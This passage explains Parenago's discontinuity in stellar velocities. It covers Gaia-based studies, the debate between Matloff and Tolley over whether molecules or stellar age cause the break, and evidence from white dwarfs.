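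Matloff predicted that Gaia, the successor to Hipparcos, would find the discontinuity far beyond the sun's neighbourhood. In *New Features of Parenago's Discontinuity from Gaia DR1 Data*, Vityazev, Popov and colleagues (2018) found it among 1,260,071 ordinary stars and 534,387 red giants up to about 5,000 light years away. This does not favour Matloff's explanation over the standard one, which also predicts a widespread discontinuity because gas clouds and spiral arms occur throughout the disc.

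Vityazev and colleagues also found that the sun's speed relative to the stars peaks at a B−V of 0.75 and then falls for redder stars, instead of levelling off. They interpret the discontinuity as part of a gradual change in the age and composition of the stars. Matloff and Alex Tolley debated this result in *Probing Parenago* (2019). Tolley pointed out that the reddest stars in the sample were younger on average than those at the peak, and that speed varied almost linearly with age. If molecules made stars move differently, the effect should not weaken in the coolest stars, which have the most molecules. Matloff replied that age has little to do with the discontinuity, and asked why it occurs where molecules first appear. But the discontinuity only roughly coincides with the first appearance of molecules, and stellar lifetimes already explain a break near that colour.

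White dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, offer a useful check because their colours do not sort them by lifetime as those of ordinary stars do. *The kinematics of Galactic disc white dwarfs in Gaia DR2* (2019) examined 78,511 of them. The fainter ones, which are older on average, lag further behind and their velocities vary more, but there is no break like Parenago's. This is expected if age causes the lag and the lifetimes of ordinary stars cause the break.

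Researchers still disagree about which gravitational disturbances moved the stars, and how much. *Calculation of the Local Standard of Rest from 20,574 Local Stars* (2008) attributes the break to a population of fast-moving stars, and mentions an earlier suggestion that the galaxy had merged with another. *Stellar Velocity Dispersion versus Age* (2025) notes that standard models of scattering do not produce velocities as widely spread as those of the Milky Way's oldest stars. Tolley suggested testing Matloff's idea directly by looking at young, cool stars. If they move like old stars of the same colour, colour matters more than age, and Matloff's proposal would deserve another look.
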